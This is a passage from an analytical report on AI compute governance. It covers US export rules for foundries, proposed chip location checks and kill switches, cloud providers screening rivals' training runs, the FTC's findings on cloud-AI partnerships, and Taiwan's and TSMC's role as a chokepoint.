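BIS's first list of approved designers had 33 names, about three-quarters of them American, including Nvidia, AMD, Google's parent Alphabet, Amazon and Cerebras. The committee that runs the Entity List decides who is added. Authorised designers are companies from Taiwan and certain partner countries that agree to give the foundry information about themselves to pass on to BIS. Authorised status was meant to be temporary. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) extended the deadline to apply for approved status from April to 31 December 2026, after which an applicant can remain authorised for only 180 days.

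For each authorised designer, the foundry fills in a questionnaire that asks whether the company is genuine, whether it appears on a US blacklist, whether a freight forwarder is the final destination, and whether anyone seems to be paying too much. The foundry must investigate any unresolved concern before it can go ahead. Every quarter it sends BIS the designer's name, the products and the quantities sold. A foundry in Taiwan thus collects commercial information about, say, a Japanese customer and reports it to Washington. BIS chose this arrangement because only a few foundries can make such chips, so checking there takes much less work than checking every designer.

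The November 2026 rule took away two of the three routes for many designers. A designer can no longer rely on a transistor count from the foundry or the packaging company if it or its ultimate parent is based in China, Russia or another listed country. The same now applies to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, according to 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*. The purpose is to stop Chinese companies from setting up front companies in South-East Asia to order chips just under the transistor limit.

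A hypothetical Singaporean company designs a 12-nanometre chip for security cameras, with 8 billion transistors. In October 2026 the foundry could ship the chip if an approved packager counted the transistors, but the count now makes no difference. Singapore is not among the partner countries whose companies can be authorised, so the designer has to get onto the approved list or the foundry has to apply for a licence. Everyone involved can verify that the chip is far too small to train a large model, but BIS has stopped accepting evidence about the chip and wants to vet the company. BIS presumably had reason to think that people were abusing the count, but the change burdens small designers, who were the main users of that route because they had no approved status, and the foundries and packagers that served them. Six of the 24 approved packagers are South Korean, and the Korean industry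 fears losing orders.

A foundry has good reason to be stricter than BIS requires. Shipping to the wrong customer can bring a fine of up to twice the value of the transaction, or worse, while turning away a small Singaporean designer costs it very little. If the foundry finds the designer's answers unsatisfactory, the designer can't appeal, because BIS has made no decision to challenge.

### Locating a chip and switching it off

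Contracts and questionnaires don't work against buyers who lie. Some advocates of chip controls want to build enforcement into the chips, so that a seller or government could locate or disable them.

A location check needs a secret key inside each chip and a server in a known place. The server sends a random number, the chip signs it with its key, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a valid reply within 5 milliseconds, the round trip is at most 1,000 kilometres, so the chip is within 500 kilometres. It could be in Johor but not in China. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip look further away, but cannot speed it up. To make a chip in China appear to be near Singapore, the smuggler would have to extract its key and sign replies from a device near the server. The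 check does not reveal who is using the chip, so it does not prevent people from renting access to it remotely.

In December 2025 Nvidia described software of roughly this kind, which data-centre operators could choose to install. An optional check does little to stop smugglers, who would not install it.

A mechanism for switching chips off is harder to build. Ansari describes a design in which each chip carries 10,000 small security blocks, each with a "usage allowance" that runs down as the chip works. To refill the allowance, the chip generates a random number, which the licence issuer signs with a private key. The blocks check the signature against a matching public key stored permanently in the chip. Each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so all 10,000 would take up about 0.5 per cent of an H100. Nobody has a working prototype. Adapting the performance counters already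 in Nvidia's chips would be cheaper, but these were made for debugging, and a determined owner could gain access to them through the firmware.

In this design, whoever holds the private key can stop the chips. If Nvidia holds it, Nvidia can stop any such chip in the world, including chips it sold years ago, and the US government can order it to do so. If BIS holds it, BIS can stop the chips without Nvidia's cooperation. Owners who held the key could protect their chips against theft but would not enforce restrictions on themselves. If the key were divided among several parties, none could act alone, but someone would have to choose the parties. Because the matching public key is stored permanently in each chip, the manufacturer could not replace it in chips already sold if a thief copied the private key.

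Chips would stop when their allowance ran out, so the key holder could shut them down by refusing to renew it. They would also stop if the office responsible for renewals closed, lost the key or fell behind with its work. A data-centre owner who today depends on Nvidia for repairs and future purchases would also depend on the key holder's continued permission to run its chips, which would be new power in the sense used earlier.

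Nvidia has tried private enforcement on a small scale. In 2021, when cryptocurrency miners were buying up its gaming cards, it used software to halve the mining speed of new cards so that more cards would go to gamers. No law required the limit. Within weeks Nvidia accidentally released a driver that removed it, and by 2022 miners had found ways around it on most cards. The episode shows that a seller can restrict one use of a chip after the sale, but that the restriction may not last.

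### The dispute over kill switches

On 31 July 2025, two weeks after the US government promised to let Nvidia sell the H20 in China again, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned the company to explain possible back doors in the chip. The regulator cited American lawmakers who wanted tracking in exported chips, and American experts who had said that location and remote shutdown technology was ready. Nvidia denied that its chips let anyone access or control them remotely.

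Nvidia went further a few days later in a blog post by David Reber, its chief security officer, who wrote that its chips do not have kill switches or back doors and should not have them. He argued mainly that anyone who finds a hidden control could exploit it, including hackers and hostile states. He recalled the Clipper chip, which the US government promoted in 1993 for encrypted telephones while keeping a copy of the keys. A researcher found a flaw in it the next year, and few people bought it. Reber accepted features such as remotely wiping a lost phone, because the owner controls them.

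The security argument is good, but it applies best to secret switches. Buyers would know about a published mechanism, outside experts could test it, and its designers could make it block new work without giving anyone access to data. Nvidia also had a commercial interest in its answer, since no Chinese company would want a chip that Washington could turn off. Even if China's regulator found no back door, the suspicion could do damage if Chinese buyers believed that Congress might one day require one.

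Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced a House version days later. As introduced, the bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require location checks in controlled chips before export. Exporters would have to tell BIS if a chip turned up in the wrong place or showed signs of tampering, and officials would study further mechanisms. Representative Bill Foster, a physicist who used to design chips, had also wanted to prevent unlicensed chips from starting, but the bill did not require that. Nvidia would therefore be legally responsible for knowing where its chips are, but not for disabling them.

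In January 2026 the House passed a separate bill to bring remote access under export law, and BIS's November rule has since covered some of the same activity.

### Whether buyers can go elsewhere

People who would rather have companies than governments enforce limits on AI can point out that a customer who dislikes Nvidia's terms can buy from AMD or rent Google's chips, but cannot choose a different export control office. A seller that abuses its position should therefore lose business to competitors.

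The AI Compute Partnership is the best evidence for this. Cloud companies objected to Nvidia approving their customers, and within two months Nvidia reportedly stepped back without any regulator intervening. But fear of antitrust law also played a part, so market pressure was not the only cause. The companies with the most reason to object were also the least able to leave. The hyperscalers never needed the programme because they can buy chips with their own money, but a pause left smaller operators with no offer at all.

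OpenAI, one of the world's largest chip buyers, lost one potential alternative to Nvidia's chips but secured another. It reportedly talked to two start-ups, Groq and Cerebras, about chips that would give users faster responses. In December 2025 Nvidia struck a $20 billion licensing deal with Groq and hired Ross, its chief executive. According to *Nvidia's $100 billion OpenAI deal has seemingly vanished*, which cites Reuters, this ended OpenAI's talks with Groq. A month later OpenAI signed a $10 billion deal with Cerebras for 750 megawatts of capacity through 2028.

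Changing supplier also helps only with terms that the supplier itself set. AMD and Cerebras are on the same list of approved designers as Nvidia, most of the leading designers depend on TSMC, and the limit of 12 million TPP applies to their chips too. A Malaysian operator can escape Nvidia's 49 per cent term by buying from AMD but will still be subject to BIS's rule. Competition also does little for people who aren't party to the contract. A Chinese start-up that loses its place in a Johor data centre was never Nvidia's customer, and the operator may be content to replace it.

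Anyone who supports private enforcement because it might prevent dangerous AI has to accept that it works only if customers cannot avoid the limits by switching sellers. If buyers can easily move to a seller with looser terms, the dangerous ones will move first, and the limits will bind mainly those who were willing to accept them. Every seller therefore has to impose the limits, either because the law requires it or because the sellers have agreed to.

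## Cloud providers that would screen their own rivals

If the law made sellers of compute enforce limits on AI, cloud companies would do much of the daily work, because most AI developers rent their chips. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) compares cloud companies to airlines, which check passengers' identities and sometimes refuse boarding, and to banks, which have to know their customers and help stop illegal transfers. A regulator could then deal with a few cloud companies instead of every developer. But unlike airlines, Google, Amazon and Microsoft compete with some of their customers, because they build AI models themselves and have invested billions in other companies that do.

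### Four jobs for a cloud company

Heim and colleagues want cloud companies to take on four jobs. As securers, they would protect customers' models from theft. Their present defences probably stop opportunists but not a foreign intelligence service. As record keepers, they would store details of who rented how much and when, so that investigators could trace a harmful model to its maker. They already have most of these records for billing. As verifiers, they would confirm customers' identities and check that customers are doing what they declared. As enforcers, they would slow, pause or cut off customers who break the rules.

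The proposal leaves room for a provider to add rules on AI development to its terms of service and enforce them without any government. Heim and colleagues present this as a sign of commitment to ethical standards. Rivals have the most to fear from this part, because the provider would write the rules, decide whether a customer had broken them and cut off the customer's access to the chips.

Heim and colleagues expect this scrutiny to have a limited effect on competition because it would apply only to customers big enough to build the most capable models. But those few customers are the companies whose models compete with the provider's own.

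### Screening one training run

Suppose a laboratory wants to rent 50,000 H100s for 100 days, in a country where developers must notify the government of any training run above 10²⁶ operations. (The United States had a reporting rule with this threshold under an executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.)

Before a customer's computation starts, the provider has the customer's name, billing address, bank details and the internet addresses from which its staff log in. A customer can fake much of this, so for very large orders Heim and colleagues suggest the kind of check banks run on risky clients, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on a company's real owners.

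The size of the order is much harder to fake. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second, so 50,000 of them could perform at most 4.3 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. Real clusters fall well short of their maximum, but at 34 per cent of it, the rate Heim and colleagues assume, the total is about 1.5 × 10²⁶, which still exceeds the reporting threshold. The provider therefore knows that the laboratory could train a reportable model, but not whether it will.

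Once the chips are running, the provider can measure their electricity use and the traffic between machines. Some providers also record how busy each chip's processor and memory are. Providers collect these readings to keep the service working. They normally design their systems so that they can't read the customer's code or training data.

The readings still indicate what kind of job is running. A big training run keeps tens of thousands of chips busy at a steady rate, moves data between them in regular patterns and exchanges little data with the internet. Chips that answer users' questions exchange a lot. Heim and colleagues recommend that the provider ask the customer to declare what it is doing, then compare the declaration with an automated classifier's output and have staff investigate doubtful cases. If the customer says it is training ten small models, for example, the traffic should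 show ten separate groups of machines.

Researchers have built classifiers of this sort from records of more than 3,000 jobs, and these told ten types of AI model apart with 95 per cent accuracy. The researchers ran most of those jobs themselves, in controlled conditions. Heim and colleagues think even a 5 per cent error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting a company to a regulator.

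Suppose a provider has 1,000 large rentals a year, 20 of which are training runs above the threshold, and its classifier gets 5 per cent of each group wrong. It catches 19 of the 20 but also flags 49 of the other 980, so about 72 per cent of its alarms are false. An employee then has to decide which of the 68 flagged rentals to investigate and how long to hold up the customers' work in the meantime. A provider could use that discretion to hurt a rival without fabricating an alarm.

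The readings show only that somebody is training a big model, not whether the model is dangerous. The provider can't tell whether the laboratory used data on viruses or ran the safety tests it promised. Confidential computing, a feature of recent chips that seals code and data off from the machine's operator, might one day let a customer prove such facts without revealing anything else. Nobody had fully tested this in commercial use when Heim and colleagues wrote.

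Under the proposal, the provider could refuse the order at the start if the identity check failed, if the customer was on a government blacklist, or if it had no proof of notifying the government. Later it could stop the run if the laboratory used more compute than approved. It could also reduce the laboratory's capacity while it investigated, as a bank holds a suspicious payment. A hold may be the most useful of these powers against a competitor, since losing two weeks can matter and the provider never has to say that it refused anyone.

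Heim and colleagues say that such a US regime would need new legal authority, formal rules on who may have how much compute, and a way to appeal. Without these, a provider that suspected a customer would rely largely on its own terms of service. The main exception today is the November 2026 rule on Chinese-headquartered customers, under which a data centre may have to turn away a tenant using the equivalent of 760 H100s.

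### Investors, landlords and competitors

In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law, ordered five companies to hand over documents about three partnerships. The resulting staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), cites public figures that put Microsoft's investment in OpenAI at $13.75 billion, Amazon's in Anthropic at $8 billion, and Google's in Anthropic at $2.55 billion. It also notes that all three investors develop their own AI models.

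The developers had to spend much of this money on the investor's own cloud. Anthropic, for instance, committed to spend $4 billion on Amazon's cloud over five years. Amazon and Google held non-voting shares in Anthropic, but investors had influence through other terms. In at least one partnership, the investor received advance notice of important decisions, and in at least one, the developer could not release a new model to its own customers before the investor's cloud had it.

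The investors also received information. One saw its partner's customer counts and weekly revenue. One document described a partnership as a "crystal ball" for the industry's future infrastructure needs. At least one cloud company had access to its partner's model outputs and planned to train its own models on them. Safety screening would tell a cloud provider with this much information little more about its partner, but a lot about the laboratories it has no stake in.

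FTC staff also warned that a cloud company might consider limiting compute for developers other than its partner. They listed this as something to watch and did not say it had happened. But scarcity was already limiting other developers' access. One of the cloud companies wrote in 2023 that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed chips in short bursts and couldn't commit to long contracts.

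Heim and colleagues worry more about the opposite bias. A provider that is also the developer, or owns part of it, has a strong reason to overlook violations and help hide them. Google's cloud, for example, would be checking Google's laboratory. A provider can also have both biases, being lenient towards its partner and strict with everyone else, and a remedy for one can make the other worse.

The staff report describes the market as it was two years ago, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both since added other cloud providers. It also does not judge whether anyone broke the law. *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025), a review by the law firm Troutman, calls the staff report's significance uncertain under the Trump administration.

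European regulators have gone further, but on a different problem. In June 2026 the European Commission took the preliminary view that the Digital Markets Act should cover Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services, according to EUbusiness' *Microsoft, Amazon Cloud face new scrutiny under EU internet rules* (2026). By October it had a draft decision and planned to adopt it in November, according to Stan's *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* (2026). The decision would name the two companies "gatekeepers", the Act's term for very large platforms that other businesses depend on.

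Designation would help a little. The Act bars designated platforms from using their business customers' non-public data to compete with them, and it makes it easier for customers to leave. Its fair access rule covers app stores, search engines and social networks but not clouds, so it would give a refused laboratory no right to chips. The plan also left out Google, which owns more AI compute than Amazon or Microsoft. In Britain, a Competition and Markets Authority inquiry group concluded in July 2025 that competition in cloud services was not working well, and recommended looking at special duties for Amazon and Microsoft. The authority had by then closed its inquiries into Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic.

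### Colossus 1, Gemini and Parler

On 6 May 2026 Anthropic and SpaceX announced that Anthropic would rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis that Elon Musk's xAI had built to train its own model, Grok. Musk had called Anthropic "evil" three months earlier. The data centre holds more than 220,000 Nvidia chips and draws over 300 megawatts. If each chip counts as one H100, that is nearly a fifth of the compute Epoch AI estimates Anthropic was using at the end of 2025.

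*Elon Musk called Anthropic 'evil' 3 months ago* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Musk then added a condition in a post, claiming that SpaceX had the right to take the chips back if Anthropic's AI did things that "harm humanity". The press release did not mention this, and it is unclear whether the contract does. Musk did not define harm or name anyone else who would judge it. The head of a competing laboratory had announced roughly the self-written rule that Heim and colleagues had in mind.

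The ordinary exit terms may matter more. Reports had described a lease at $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, about $45 billion in all. Later in May Musk wrote that the lease ran for only 180 days, after which either side could cancel with 90 days' notice, and that SpaceX had asked for the short term because it might need the chips back if compute became "super tight". The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* notes that SpaceX's stock-market filing mentioned the 90-day exit but not the 180-day term. The two descriptions differ less than they seem to, since a lease to 2029 that either side can end with 90 days' notice guarantees the tenant only about 90 days. If the lease began when the companies announced it, the 180 days ran out in early November, and SpaceX could now give notice without claiming that Anthropic had harmed anyone.

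Google's dealings with Meta show a supplier holding back capacity without mentioning safety at all. In June 2026 the Financial Times reported that Google had limited Meta's use of its Gemini models because it could not supply as much computing capacity as Meta wanted. Constantin (2026), in *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta*, summarises the report. Meta had been using Gemini to remove harmful posts and scams. It told staff to use the models more sparingly and moved work to a model of its own. (Meta was buying answers from a finished model here, and not renting chips, but the answers come from the same stock of chips.)

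The shortage was probably real, since Google limited several customers and agreed to pay SpaceX for capacity. But Google still had to decide how much to keep for itself and whose share to cut, and its limits hit Meta particularly hard. Neither Google nor Meta commented, so outsiders can't tell whether Meta's share fell further because it was the biggest customer or because it is a competitor.

The closest thing to an accusation that a cloud provider used its rules as a pretext comes from outside AI. In January 2021, days after the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon's cloud business gave the social network Parler about a day's notice before suspending it, citing posts that encouraged violence. Parler sued, claiming among other things that Amazon wanted to help Twitter, a larger customer. A federal judge found very little evidence for this and refused to order Amazon to restore the service. Parler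 was offline for about five weeks and dropped the case in March.

None of these episodes is an established case of a provider using safety screening as a pretext to refuse a rival. Musk stated a condition, Google's reported reason was capacity, and Parler could not support its claim. This is weak reassurance, because hardly anyone screens training runs for safety yet and providers have had little chance to abuse the practice. A provider that can cite a shortage also doesn't need a safety excuse.

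### When a wrongful refusal pays

A provider that cares only about money gains from a wrongful refusal when

G > L + p × F

where G is what it gains from delaying the rival, L is the rent it loses, p is the chance that someone proves the refusal was wrongful, and F is the penalty if they do.

Scarcity changes both G and L. When chips are plentiful, a laboratory that one provider refuses can quickly rent chips elsewhere, while the provider's chips sit idle. When chips are scarce, the laboratory has to wait, and the provider finds a new customer within days. The table gives an example with 50,000 chips at $2 per chip per hour, or $73 million a month. All the numbers are invented.

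| | Plentiful chips | Scarce chips |
|---|---|---|
| Delay to the rival | 1 month | 4 months |
| Gain, at $50 million per month of delay (G) | $50 million | $200 million |
| Time the chips stand empty | 6 months | half a month |
| Lost rent (L) | $438 million | $36.5 million |
| Expected penalty, a 5% chance of $1 billion (p × F) | $50 million | $50 million |
| Net result for the provider | loses $438 million | gains $113.5 million |

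The same refusal, under the same law, goes from ruinous to profitable when supply becomes scarce. To deter it then with a $1 billion penalty, the chance of proof would have to rise from 5 per cent to about 16 per cent.

Some providers can refuse even more cheaply than this. In the FTC's documents, one cloud company reassured itself that if its partner ran out of money, it could resell the capacity or use it internally. It was planning for a default, but the arithmetic is the same for a refusal. A company with its own laboratory always has one more tenant waiting. CoreWeave, which doesn't compete in leading AI models, has no such use for empty chips and gains little from delaying a customer. (Nvidia, which has guaranteed some of CoreWeave's capacity and reportedly wanted to approve other cloud companies' tenants, might have views of its own.)

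A cloud provider's stakes in its customers also affect its incentive to delay them. Delaying Anthropic would lower the value of Google's shares in the company, so the investment gives Anthropic some protection. The same investment gives Google more reason to delay a laboratory in which it owns no shares, because the delay would benefit both Google's models and its stake in Anthropic.

The model leaves out reputation, which is probably the main deterrent to abuse. Other customers would notice if Amazon cut off a laboratory on a flimsy excuse, and some would leave, so the true loss is larger than the rent on one contract. That protection is weaker in a shortage, when other customers have no provider to switch to. And if a provider believed that a few months' lead in AI would decide who dominates the industry, G could exceed any fine a court is likely to impose.

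### What could be done about it

The cheapest remedy is to make providers put their reasons in writing when they refuse, pause or cut back a large customer, and send a copy to someone outside the company. This raises p because the reasons can be checked. A claim that a laboratory exceeded its approved total can be compared with the meter readings, and a claim of shortage can be compared with who received the chips the following week. The duty should cover refusals for lack of capacity too, or providers will use shortage as their pretext. Giving reasons can tip off a guilty customer, which is why US banks may not tell clients that they have reported them as suspicious. A provider could therefore give its reasons to a reviewer at once and to the customer later, much as the courts in the Ralls case let a hearing follow a national security decision.

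Third-party screening would go further by taking the decision away from the provider, which would pass on its readings and carry out instructions. With confidential computing, a laboratory might eventually be able to prove directly to the screener what it was doing. A provider could still tamper with the readings, so the spot checks, whistleblower protection and provider licences that Heim and colleagues suggest would be useful. The larger drawback is that this creates another gatekeeper. If the screener were BIS, a refused laboratory would have been turned down by an office whose decisions courts hardly review, instead of by a biased provider.

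Internal firewalls, which stop a cloud company's compliance staff from sharing what they see with its AI laboratory, are easier to set up. Large providers already restrict and log which employees can open customers' data. But firewalls mainly protect information, and much of the sensitive information in the FTC's documents reached the investors through contracts, regular meetings and engineers working inside each other's companies. A firewall does less to stop a provider from refusing to serve a rival, because the chief executive oversees both the compliance staff and the laboratory and already knows who the competitors are.

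A duty to serve would require a provider to accept any customer that meets published conditions, on equal terms, as telephone companies have long had to do. US antitrust law doesn't generally impose such a duty. In 2004 the Supreme Court held in *Verizon v. Trinko* that even a monopolist rarely has to help its rivals. The duty works best when there is spare capacity, which is when a laboratory needs it least. In a shortage, the rule would have to specify whether the provider's own laboratory waits with everyone else. A proportional rule could cut every user, including the provider's laboratory, by the same percentage, but a regulator would have to see the provider's whole capacity plan to enforce it. The duty would also need an exception for genuine violations, and providers and customers would probably dispute when it applied.

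Heim and colleagues mention a more drastic option, limiting the partnerships themselves, and note that many industries restrict how a platform's owner may trade on it. Separating Google's cloud from its AI laboratory would remove most of G, and with it the temptation to screen Google's own models leniently. It would also break up a company whose parts work well together, and no regulator is close to ordering it.

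Laboratories can spread their work over several clouds to shorten the delay that any one refusal causes. The biggest developers already do this, but it takes time and money. Changes to OpenAI's public code suggest that it was still moving to Microsoft's cloud 17 months after their partnership began in 2019. Amazon's and Google's own chips are available only through their clouds, so a laboratory that has written its software for them must rewrite parts of it to move elsewhere. Developers can move the job of answering users between clouds fairly easily, but a single large training run normally needs its chips in one place, so a refusal in the run's second month would be much more disruptive.

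Spreading work among providers also conflicts with screening. A laboratory that wants to hide a large training run would divide it among several providers. To catch this, Heim and colleagues suggest that providers share information about large customers in a form that protects privacy. But from outside, an honest laboratory guarding against a hostile provider looks much the same as a dishonest one avoiding the threshold. If providers also shared their refusals, one provider's mistaken or malicious refusal could follow the laboratory to every other cloud. An independent body that pooled the usage figures, and passed on a refusal only after reviewing it, would reduce this danger, though somebody would have to keep the providers from running it.

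## Taiwan and TSMC as an exposed chokepoint

Most of the controls described so far restrict who gets new chips, so they depend on a continued supply. The best chips come mainly from Taiwan, which China claims and whose ports the Chinese navy could try to close. TSMC decides whose orders its factories there fill, and Taiwan's government decides which of TSMC's technology may leave the island. The US government can pressure both TSMC and Taiwan's government.

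### Why the newest chips still come from Taiwan

Chipmakers name each generation of manufacturing technology after a length, such as 3 nanometres, that no longer matches anything on the chip. The newest generation in mass production is 2-nanometre, which TSMC has made in high volume since the last quarter of 2025, according to Focus Taiwan (2026). 黃 (2026), in *台積電法說》全年營收成長上修至44%*, reports that 2-nanometre chips brought in 8 per cent of TSMC's revenue from wafers (the silicon discs that carry the chips) in the third quarter of 2026, up from 3 per cent in the second, and TSMC plans to double its capacity in 2027.

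TSMC starts new process generations in Taiwan because the engineers who develop them work there, close to their suppliers, and because moving a process takes years. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, said in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that developing a new generation, building the capacity and reaching high volume now takes five to seven years.

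TSMC has nonetheless raised its planned investment in Arizona from $12 billion in 2020 to $265 billion. According to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026), the company broke ground on a fifth factory there on 4 December 2026 and had to correct President Trump, who put the total at $365 billion that day. The table also draws on Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026), Electronics360's *TSMC to build 5 more Arizona fabs* (2026) and the October earnings call transcript in Wallstreetcn's *台积电法说会* (2026).

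| Plant | Technology | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona, first factory | 4-nanometre | High volume since late 2024 |
| Arizona, second | 3-nanometre | Building finished in 2025, production planned for the third quarter of 2027 |
| Arizona, third | 2-nanometre and its successor A16 | Production planned by the end of the decade |
| Arizona, fourth | 2-nanometre and A16 | Site preparation under way by July 2026 |
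| Arizona, fifth | Not announced | Ground broken in December 2026, no production date |
| Arizona, packaging | Advanced packaging | Early construction in 2026, reportedly opening by 2028 |
| Kumamoto, Japan, second factory | 3-nanometre | Production planned for 2028 |

TSMC's first Arizona factory gets about as many working chips from each wafer as its factories in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional $100 billion investment in Arizona*, so the technology works outside Taiwan. Production abroad costs more, though, and TSMC expects its foreign factories to lower its gross margin by 2 to 3 percentage points in the next few years and by 3 to 4 points later. On third-quarter revenue of $46.7 billion, 3 points would be $1.4 billion.

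Taiwan will stay well ahead even if TSMC builds everything it has promised. In July Taiwan's economy ministry counted 19 advanced factories and packaging plants on the island, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan* (2026), and TSMC plans 13 more there. It will have 12 in the United States. If all 44 were the same size, Arizona would have just over a quarter of the capacity, and some of the plants will not open until the 2030s. Focus Taiwan's *U.S. unlikely to match TSMC's Taiwan production capacity* (2026) reports that Taiwan's economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, thinks the United States is unlikely to match TSMC's capacity in Taiwan.

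Packaging is the weaker link. An AI processor can't be used until a packaging plant mounts it beside its high-bandwidth memory, and TSMC does most of this work in Taiwan. *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan* (Qin and Yang, 2026) describes how the company is turning sugarcane fields in Chiayi county into one of the world's largest packaging bases. Until the Arizona packaging plant opens, most AI processors made in Phoenix will have to cross the Pacific for packaging, and the South Korean memory packaged with them will have to cross the East China Sea. Intel sells a rival packaging technology, which Wei welcomed because TSMC's own packaging capacity was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth".

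Foreign factories could still matter a good deal for AI. The Kumamoto plant will process 15,000 wafers a month, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan government approves TSMC's 3nm upgrade for second Japan fab* (2026). About 60 chips of the largest size fit on a wafer, and each of Nvidia's Rubin processors uses two of them, so the plant could make parts for up to 450,000 processors a month. Even if half the chips were defective, the plant could supply about three times the 72,000 processors that Nvidia was shipping in racks each month by December 2026. But TSMC would have to reserve the whole plant for Nvidia, which it has given no sign of doing, and the supply of memory and packaging would have to keep up.

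### TSMC's hold over its customers

TSMC cannot make enough advanced chips to meet demand. TrendForce's *TSMC N3 Tightens on AI Demand* (2026) notes that TSMC normally stops adding capacity once a generation reaches its planned volume, but is now building three more 3-nanometre factories. Wei still called the gap between supply and demand "very big" in July, and said TSMC was working with customers to divide wafers between different types of processor. A customer who dislikes its share can't quickly leave, because switching foundries takes about five years, according to Wei.

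TSMC could probably charge far more than it does. Wei said that customers would not survive prices four or five times as high, and that TSMC wants them to succeed. That is sensible business and he may well mean it, but customers have no other protection against higher prices. Prices also depend on where TSMC makes the chips (三立新聞網, *台積Q3法說／估全年營收成長44% 魏哲家曝晶圓定價*, 2026), so a company that wants chips made outside Taiwan in case of a blockade presumably pays extra.

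TSMC also learns a great deal about the AI industry's plans. Wei joked that every customer tells him the truth about its needs, but that the truths don't add up. To avoid making chips that end up in a warehouse, TSMC checks how far its customers' customers have got with their data centres, including the buildings, locations and racks. Few governments know as much, and any government that could compel TSMC to share this information would already have a large part of a compute registry.

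Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* that people in the supply chain heard TSMC asserting its bargaining power more openly in the October earnings call. When analysts asked about Terafab, a chip factory that Elon Musk plans to build, Wei said that TSMC might use the factory's capacity, but only if TSMC ran the factory.

### What Taipei can keep at home

Taiwan's government has the narrower power to restrict where TSMC uses its newest technology. A 2025 amendment to the Industrial Innovation Act lets officials attach conditions to companies' overseas investments (Heise, *TSMC not allowed to produce chips with cutting-edge tech in the US*) and introduced penalties for violations (Tom's Hardware, *Taiwan's government strengthens 'silicon shield'*). The government uses the amendment to enforce its "N minus 1" rule, which requires factories abroad to be at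 least one generation behind the best in Taiwan. A minister confirmed that the rule covers TSMC's American plants (TVBS News, *Taiwan enforces protection rule on TSMC's U.S. investment*, 2025). RobotDyn's *Taiwan Ensures Chip Mastery by Holding TSMC's Top Tech Within Borders* reports that a deputy minister has since described a stricter gap of two generations.

The difference between the two versions may depend on when officials count the generations. *Japan could get TSMC's 3-nanometer chips under new plan* (TVBS News, 2026) reports that Wei discussed making 3-nanometre chips in Kumamoto with Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, in February 2026. Taiwan's economy ministry approved the plan in March. Taiwan's best technology was then 2-nanometre, so Kumamoto would be one generation behind, which breaks the stricter rule. But Kumamoto is due to open in 2028, when TSMC plans to start volume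 production of the next generation, A14, and Kumamoto would then be two generations behind.

The "N minus 1" version has probably changed little so far. It has allowed 3-nanometre production abroad since TSMC began making 2-nanometre chips in volume in Taiwan at the end of 2025, but TSMC will not start 3-nanometre production in Arizona until the second half of 2027. Under the stricter version, even that date would be too early, because A14 is not due until 2028. The rule will matter more if American customers press TSMC to close the gap between Arizona and Taiwan. AMD already says it plans to use A14 in Arizona, although neither company has given a date.

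Taiwan's government can also refuse to export finished chips, and it came close to doing so in a dispute unrelated to AI. In September 2025 it announced restrictions on chip exports to South Africa, which was trying to move Taiwan's unofficial embassy out of the capital. Taiwan suspended the measure two days later and offered talks.

### What Washington can demand

The US government has power over both TSMC and Taipei. The foreign direct product rule lets it decide whom TSMC may supply, and it can put tariffs on Taiwan's exports. It is also Taiwan's most important international backer and arms supplier, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan says its companies plan to invest another $25b in US* (2026), so Taipei has to consider how refusing US demands on chips might affect its defence.

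The United States and Taiwan agreed a trade deal in January 2026. It set a 15 per cent tariff on Taiwanese goods, according to Bloomberg's *Taiwan Denies US Deal Harms Economy as TSMC Builds Abroad* (2026). Taiwanese companies promised to invest at least $250 billion in the United States, and Taiwan's government promised credit guarantees for the same amount. A chipmaker that builds American factories may import a limited quantity of chips free of the special semiconductor tariffs. This allowance is 2.5 times the planned American capacity during construction and falls to 1.5 times once the factories are finished.

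TSMC announced another $100 billion for Arizona in July, which the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) attributes to the deal. Wei credited demand from American customers and said the schedule would depend on the market. Both explanations may be right. Wei's gained some support on the October call, when he said TSMC was also considering Texas because it did not want to leave business to others. In September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick expected Taiwan to announce a further $20 billion to $30 billion, according to Taipei Times' *Taiwan to announce at least US$20bn in US chip investments* (2026). Taipei Times' *Taiwan firms plan new US investment* (2026) reports that Taiwan's economy ministry confirmed $20 billion, mostly from chip and AI server companies.

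Trump has said that Taiwan "took" America's chip industry. An American scholar rejects that claim in Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan, U.S. are semiconductor partners, not rivals* (2026). Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, insists that the investments extend the island's industry rather than relocate it. Taipei relies on Washington for weapons, but Washington wants the factories that Taipei regards as part of its defence.

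### The silicon shield

Many people in Taiwan believe that the chip industry protects the island. The journalist Craig Addison called it a "silicon shield" in 2000, and Tsai Ing-wen's government later called it a "divine mountain that guards the nation". In this view, China would hesitate to attack because its own manufacturers need Taiwanese chips, of which they imported more than $100 billion worth in 2021. If China attacked anyway, the United States and others would have to help Taiwan or let their own industries stop.

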